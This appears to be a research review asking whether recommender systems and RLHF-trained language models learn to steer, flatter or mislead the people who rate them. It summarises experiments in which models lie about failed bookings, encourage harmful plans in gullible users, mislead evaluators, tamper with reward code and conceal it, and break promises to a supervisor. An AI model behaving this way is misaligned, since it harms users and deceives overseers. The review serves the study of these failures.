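It is also unclear how much the steering increased the reward. A crude comparison system, which showed articles at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the steering strategy when a less manipulative one would have done about as well. But the comparison system would also have shown a left-wing user about three right-wing articles by chance, so some of its reward probably came from polarising people.

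They disagree that changing users' interests is a kind of reward-function tampering. A recommender's reward function counts clicks and stays fixed, while the user is part of the world the recommender acts in. They call this "transition tampering" because the recommender changes how the world responds to its actions.

Someone could also deliberately build a recommender to change users' opinions. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, but did not claim that platforms were already doing this. Russell's claim is more surprising because the recommender he describes is rewarded only for clicks.

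### How a short-sighted learner acquires the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why a recommender may change its users even if it is optimized only for the next click. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a system causes in the data it receives. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, changing people's interests, or driving away people who are hard to predict. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may lose its moderate readers and find the remaining ones easier to please.

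The shift can also be desirable. If a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen. Krueger and colleagues therefore focus on whether a system has learned to seek a shift that its designers did not want.

They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. Making the learner consider only immediate rewards is meant to hide the incentive to change users. But developers often add an outer training loop that compares several learners and keeps the best. In *population-based training*, many copies of a system learn in parallel, and the outer loop periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

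If one copy happens to make its users easier to predict, its own learning rule doesn't reinforce this, because the benefit isn't immediate. But by the next comparison, its users have changed and its score is higher, so the outer loop makes more copies of it. Influence on users can therefore spread through the population even though each learner optimizes only for immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues designed a deliberately simple environment, a "unit test", to show whether this has happened. At each step, an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

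| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +½ | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one, so an agent that considers only the present should defect. But an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½. Frequent cooperation therefore shows that training has rewarded the agent for the future effects of its actions. In a recommender, cooperating would be like giving up a click today to make the user easier to please tomorrow.

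Ordinary short-sighted learners nearly always defected. When the researchers added population-based training, agents often cooperated, especially with large populations and frequent comparisons. In a second test, systems predicted two random numbers that average zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one number is a bad prediction, but it makes the other less variable next time. Systems with population-based training learned to make the bad guess.

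Some agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, which left no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and is collecting the reward for that. The outer loop cannot separate the reward for the earlier choice from the reward for the current one. Q-learning made a similar error without an outer loop. Although the researchers set it to give future rewards no weight, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

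They also tried *context swapping*, a remedy that moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. It reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most versions of the unit tests, but did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation.

In the news simulation, showing people an article increases their interest in its topic and also affects how likely similar users are to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60%, they caused less, so a recommender may have to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing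 its users. As in the other simulation, the researchers built in the possibility of changing users.

Ordinary product testing could create a similar outer loop. A company might try two ranking algorithms on separate groups of users and keep whichever gets more engagement. If the test lasts long enough for one algorithm to make its users easier to engage, the company will tend to choose that algorithm without knowing why it won. Very short tests would mostly miss this effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience suggesting that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

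### Experiments on real feeds

The best evidence that a commercial feed changes people comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American X users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

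Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. People who tried the algorithmic feed had started to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, since the algorithm could already have influenced whom people followed. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

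So X's algorithm changed some users, whether or not one regards their new opinions as corrupted, but it is much less clear that X gained engagement because of those changes. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so people may have engaged more because they saw more popular posts. The experiment also found no significant effect on *affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. It did not test whether training had favoured the algorithm because of its effect on opinions.

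Even the engagement advantage may vary. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses simulation to estimate that a chronological feed would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average, but increase engagement in about a third of months.

Stray and colleagues tried to make feeds less polarising. In their study of 9,386 people, a browser extension changed some participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election, while the others kept their normal feeds for comparison. One of the five alternative rankings promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added articles from 95 credible news sources.

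Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of 2.1 points in a shorter experiment on X that changed the ranking of hostile political posts. The content of a feed can therefore at least slightly influence how people feel about their political opponents.

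If polarised users were more profitable, one might expect less polarising feeds to lose engagement. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase on X fits poorly with Russell's account, but it is not decisive, because the new posts could have been more or less engaging in themselves, whether or not the users changed. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

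Experiments on video recommendations have found less influence on attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. In the fourth, the researchers assigned people videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

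The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they spent on the site, but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so this is evidence against rapid radicalisation, not against the slow process Russell described. Liu and colleagues also say they cannot rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups.

Their results show that recommendations can change what people do without changing their opinions. Chan and Saha (2025) found something similar in *The Ranking Effect* when they showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on a simulated Reddit feed. Posts lower in the ranking received about 40% less engagement, but people did not consider them less relevant, trustworthy or well made. Few participants mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. A platform therefore can't conclude from a change in a user's clicks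 that the user's interests have changed.

Audits with automated accounts examine what an algorithm recommends. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) compared bots that copied real people's viewing with bots that followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. Co-author Manoel Ribeiro said that users who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do (quoted in Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). This is evidence that YouTube was not pushing typical viewers towards extremes at the time. But bots have no opinions to change, so the audit could not measure how the recommendations affected people.

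None of these experiments compared a platform's recommender with one trained as if users never changed. That comparison would test the most distinctive part of Russell's claim. Some platforms use methods that can plan ahead. According to a reply to the forum post, Facebook has experimented with a form of Q-learning to decide when to send notifications, though it is unclear whether planning ahead made any difference there.

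### What people click on and what they say they want

A ranking can also get high engagement by exploiting reactions people already have. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. They found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. Stray and colleagues note that users in this study reported feeling angry or sad when they read the political tweets the ranking recommended.

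In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

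Epstein and colleagues found that people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but were more willing to reply to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post that conflicts with their values may therefore be shown more posts like it, and argue with those too.

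Both studies suggest that engagement is a poor measure of what people want from a feed, but neither shows that the feed changed its users. If X only learns which posts provoke someone, that is ordinary reward hacking. It would be user tampering if the feed earned more replies by making the person more argumentative. Epstein and colleagues did not test their proposed loop causally, and their evidence about individual engagement comes from only 961 reactions by 149 people.

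### Engagement bait

People who write posts also have reason to influence the reactions that a ranking counts. *Engagement bait* is a post that asks readers for those reactions directly, for example by telling them to like it if they are an Aries or to tag a friend who loves pizza. Facebook's ranking counted likes, comments and shares, so page owners who asked for these reactions could reach more people. Readers who complied did not necessarily think the post was worth seeing. This is tampering through people, much like a car salesperson asking customers for tens. Here the page owner steers the reader, whose interests need not change.

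Facebook announced in December 2017 that it would show posts asking for votes, reactions, shares, tags or comments to fewer people. Its staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to recognise these requests. The company also promised stricter penalties for pages that repeatedly made them. It exempted genuine requests for help or advice, such as appeals to find a missing child, fundraising and questions about where to travel.

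The exception is sensible, but it means Facebook has to judge why someone is asking. A page owner who only wants comments can get them with a question about travel or one about star signs. Page owners can also provoke an argument without asking for a reply, which may work even better on a platform that weights replies as heavily as X does.

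## Do language models trained on human ratings learn to steer the raters?

A recommender can influence people only by choosing what to show them, but a language model can argue with its raters, flatter them or lie to them, and this may affect the rating immediately. Researchers can also test for this influence more directly in a language model, by training it on ratings and reading what it writes. Williams and colleagues did this in the experiment that the booking assistant comes from.

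### Training on thumbs-up

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by a second language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated ones thumbs-down, then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up ratings because it needs only a verdict on each conversation, not a comparison between two answers. The researchers repeated this process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

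The conversations came from 28 kinds of situation in four environments.

| Environment | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket, which the booking tool cannot deliver | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
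| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A question that gives away the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Before training, the model gave almost no harmful replies except in some of the action-advice conversations. KTO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and the best-rated replies went against its safety training. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

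Besides lying and talking users out of the trip, the booking assistant learned to act as if it had not yet tried to book, for example by asking for more details. This keeps users from learning that the booking failed until after they have given their rating.

In the action-advice setting, the user asks the chatbot for advice, decides what to do, and then reports how it went. Simulated users who chose the harmful act enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model could therefore earn better ratings by getting users to do something harmful between messages, and it learned to make such acts much more likely. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, since harmful acts don't reliably go well. They suggest that a model could learn which users are likely to have a good short-term experience and encourage only them.

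### When only 2% of users are gameable

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. This is plausible when users can't see the booking error, but much less plausible in therapy conversations, where many people would rate an uncomfortable truth above encouragement to relapse. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. The gameable users, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The other users came across as independent and didn't give it good ratings.

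Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also did this when these users were not described as gullible, so it can evidently pick up on other differences.

A hypothetical example shows why training favours encouraging only gameable users. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and encouragement raises their chance of giving a thumbs-up from 20% to 80% but lowers everyone else's from 80% to 20%. Compared with a model that encourages nobody, a model that encourages everybody gains 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 percentage points in its average rating from gameable users and loses 0.98 × 60 = 58.8 from the rest. A model that encourages only the gameable users gains the 1.2 points and loses nothing. Someone who reads 100 random conversations would see two with gameable users on average, and has a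 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually knows nothing about the stranger who will compare its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters lose this protection when they hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

### Safeguards that taught subtler steering

Developers would not normally train on thumbs-up alone, so Williams and colleagues added two public datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers to every round of training. Even when this safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. One possible reason is that a model can satisfy the safety examples by behaving well in general while still making an exception for the few users who reward harmful behaviour.

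The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully before each round of training. They tested a plain instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the filtered-out conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

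In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter caught false claims of success but not doubts about the weather in New York, so those doubts kept getting good ratings. This may be worse for users, who eventually discover that a ticket does not exist but may never realise that the model talked them out of a trip.

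The filter had a different weakness on therapy talk and political questions. It removed much of the harmful material and left borderline conversations for the model to train on, but the model still learned to produce openly harmful replies. Training seems to have extended the pattern in the borderline examples to replies that the filter would have removed.

A developer would not have discovered any of this from standard tests. On two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% had been gameable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without making the therapy model much safer, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked. A language model used to check the conversations could detect open encouragement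 of harm but sometimes missed subtler steering. This check also required conversations like those used in training, which outsiders seldom have.

### What simulated users can show

The ratings are the weakest part of this experiment. In three of the four environments, the same small Llama model played both the assistant and the users, so the assistant may have learned to exploit peculiarities of Llama that people do not share. Williams and colleagues also decided in advance what a gullible user would reward. Their results show that an assistant can learn to identify and exploit such users, but not how many there are or how much manipulation they would accept. Williams and colleagues reply that the number hardly matters if the assistant can learn to target gullible users when they make up only 2% of the total.

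They found the same pattern with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. These are small models, and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When they tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm did not increase noticeably. It is therefore unclear whether a model could learn to steer a user over weeks, as Russell fears recommenders do.

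The experiment also gives little evidence about whether the model planned its influence. Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model write private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often included proposals to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who find arguments for what they already want to do. But the reasoning a model writes may not be what produces its answer. Training clearly selected the influence, and the written plans may have been justifications that accompanied it.

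### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether real people judge a model's outputs less accurately after the model is trained with RLHF. For one task, they recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

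The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with their evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63).

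| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes for both question-answering models, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on those written before it.

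Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer might start by defending one choice and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read and better at passing the sort of tests people write. One program passed every test its evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

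When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far this finding applies to ordinary RLHF. Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to how Wen and colleagues trained the models. The code cut each story so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could not check whether answers were correct. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer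 correctly. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. They conclude that it was fragile. But their test is rather strict, because a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same, which is close to what the human evaluators experienced.

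The programming experiment has a milder version of the same flaw. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have pushed the model towards dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with people.

According to the critics, Wen and colleagues defended the limits as realistic because human raters often cannot check a long source either. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the story from the reward model, but not of hiding it from the model that has to answer, since a company would normally let its model read the document. The human results therefore show that a model can become better at misleading people when persuasion is the only thing that earns it reward. If the model can find the right answer and its judge can check it, being right may earn more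 reward than misleading the judge. The evidence is weakest for the cases in between, where a model can find the right answer but its rater can check only part of it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

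OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it did not publish a comparison that isolates their effect. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the simpler explanation that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

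OpenAI's review before the launch relied partly on the same kind of evidence. The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it responded positively.

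Thumbs-up ratings from test users aren't an independent check on a model trained on thumbs-up ratings. If flattery wins ratings in training, it will probably win them in the trial too, and the trial will seem to confirm that the training worked. The testers' unease was closer to an independent check, but OpenAI gave it less weight because it was subjective. The company has since said it will block a launch over such concerns even when the user trial goes well. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that people come to regret, but less with a model that gradually changes what satisfies them.

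The episode is the clearest case of a deployed model whose training rewarded it for pleasing its raters. The flattery counts as feedback gaming, but nothing OpenAI published suggests the model had learned to pick out vulnerable users or that it was trying to secure good ratings.

### Why flattering answers get good ratings

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how people rate this kind of agreement and how it affects them. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers. When people asked for general personal advice, the models endorsed their actions 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members judge who is at fault in a quarrel. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, although the forum had judged the writer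 to be in the wrong in every case.

In two experiments, an AI either agreed or disagreed with people about a personal conflict. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single response. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares people who got agreement with those who did not.

| | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
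|---|---|---|
| Quality rating of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The answers that people rated more highly therefore also changed how they saw the dispute. Participants did not seem to notice the bias. They described the AI as objective or fair about equally often whether or not it had agreed with them.

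A difference of 9% is small for any one person, but training can amplify it if it is consistent across many raters. However, Cheng and colleagues may overstate what a developer would lose by making a chatbot more balanced. In the live experiment, they instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The result shows that people prefer agreement to opposition, but they might have liked a balanced chatbot as much as an agreeable one.

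Real ratings support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' theories that someone was persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word. Some of these users regretted it immediately and told Claude that the message did not sound like them.

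Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably correct for this, and sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

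Sharma and colleagues' study establishes that a company training on these ratings would, on average, reward risky conversations more than others. It did not test whether training on ratings had caused any of this behaviour. Users often asked for the verdicts and scripts, and someone who wants confirmation will probably rate it highly. Claude risked distorting people's beliefs mainly by agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely made things up. The share of risky conversations in the rated set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers say this could reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

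### Accurate ratings that teach the wrong lesson

RLHF can also go wrong when nobody has flattered or deceived the raters. *Alignment Tampering* demonstrates this with a model that the researchers deliberately trained to respond to prompts containing "can you" sometimes with a good answer that mentioned "AI" and sometimes with a poor answer that did not.

The researchers sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had another language model, GPT-4.1, rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human raters. They then paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. In 41% of the pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. Human raters, choosing the better answer as the researchers had asked, produced a similar imbalance of 36% to 1.3%. When two answers had nearly the same content, GPT-4.1 usually preferred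 the one that left "AI" out, so it did not favour the word itself.

A comparison records which answer is better but not why, so the reward model learned to score answers higher for both quality and the word "AI". In new pairs with similar content, it gave the higher score to the answer with the word 77% of the time. After RLHF, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. The researchers also planted nine other habits, including sexist claims, advertising for Tesla and Coca-Cola, and statements about the model's own survival. All nine became more common when the researchers generated several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

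This differs from tampering through people, because each rating reflects what the designer asked about. The error arises when the reward model generalises from those ratings. More careful raters would not solve the problem, and might make it worse by choosing the good answers more consistently. The problem depends on which answers the raters see, and in RLHF the model in training usually produces those answers.

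The effect depends on the link between quality and the unwanted habit. When the researchers made answers with and without the habit equally good, training no longer amplified it. Since they created the link themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often one arises by accident. That could happen if, for example, a model's best-written training texts on a subject mostly shared a political slant. A model could also create the link on purpose, to protect one of its tendencies from training, by doing its best work only when it expressed that tendency. The experiment doesn't test whether any model would do this.

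### From pleasing people to pleasing a grader

A model that learns to please people might also learn something more general about getting reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes training a model on a series of tasks in which it could cheat. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, which they had never trained it to change.

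The model edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide this in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter people substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. This is some evidence that tampering through people can lead to direct tampering, although the rate was only about 0.14%. The reward function in the test always returned −10, so the model may have made some of the edits to fix what looked like a bug. Anthropic also stresses that the setup was artificial, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty and told the model that it was in training.

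*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models act on what they believe will earn reward. It studies partly trained versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. This is hard to test because a model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

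To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents described the opposite. The researchers put these claims in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

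Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete the task only with that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

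Before it had read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The documents therefore did not teach it to break promises. The change in its behaviour came from believing that honesty would be rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly on average with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The changes were much smaller when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. In a separate test, an open model became far more sensitive to the grader's supposed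 preferences after it learned to cheat on its tasks, with the average shift rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results bear on the dispute between Cohen and Turner about whether training produces agents that pursue reward. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when it gained a new belief about what its grader wanted, which is closer to what Cohen expects. The researchers count this behaviour as reward-seeking whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

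None of this is yet evidence that the model would steer people. The grader in the documents was an automated program, and the model adapted to its supposed preferences without trying to change them. The model did deceive its human supervisor when it broke its promise, but the supervisor's opinion did not determine its score. A reward-seeking model with a human grader would have a reason to influence that person's judgement, though it might find honest work easier. An experiment could test this by giving a model the chance to mislead two people, only one of whom it believes is grading it, and comparing how it treats them.

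## How well can AI systems move the people who judge them, and have they tried?

A reward-seeking model has little reason to try to influence a human grader unless the attempt is likely to work. In several experiments, researchers told language models to change people's minds and measured how well they succeeded. These experiments provide little evidence about what models do without such instructions. The best evidence on that comes from agents that have put pressure on people during tests or ordinary use.

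### Policies, investments and supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave their opinion of a public policy, or their preference between two fictitious investment funds or two fictitious health supplements. They then learned more about the subject and answered again.

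The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. Under *explicit steering*, people chatted with Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side and use particular manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, the model had the same secret goal, but the researchers did not ask it to manipulate anyone and told it not to deceive people or make things up. In the control condition, people only read cards, which also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided information.

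The table shows two effects. People *changed sides* if they started against the favoured option and ended up for it. They *grew surer* if they started neutral or in favour and moved at least half the remaining distance to full support.

| Subject | Effect | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Grew surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
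| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Grew surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Grew surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Some people also acted on what the model told them. About 40% of those who discussed a policy with the model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. In the finance experiments, participants could stake a small bonus on their chosen investments, and about 61% of those who talked to the model did so, compared with 52% of the others. The model had no clear effect on donations to a campaign group, on requests for financial advice, or on anything people did in the health experiments.

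In the health experiments, people who talked to the model under non-explicit steering were less likely than people who only read cards to become more certain. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. They made 58% of people more certain, compared with 17% for the finance cards, so some of the difference between topics comes from the cards rather than the model.

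### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet people changed sides about equally often in the two conditions (49% and 46%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

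One likely reason is that the model argued for one side throughout the conversation in both conditions. If ordinary arguments accounted for most of the persuasion, adding some fear and guilt would not change much. Some cues also seem to work better than others. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common, but people who encountered them were less likely to come round to the model's view. People were more likely to come round when the model disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. A total count of cues therefore combines tactics that may persuade people and tactics that may backfire.

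These correlations don't prove that fear and guilt put people off. The researchers did not vary individual cues at random, and the model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. The cue counts are also uncertain, because the model that produced them agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples. Instructions to manipulate did sometimes help. Under explicit steering, more people changed sides about supplements and more became surer about investments. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused those gains.

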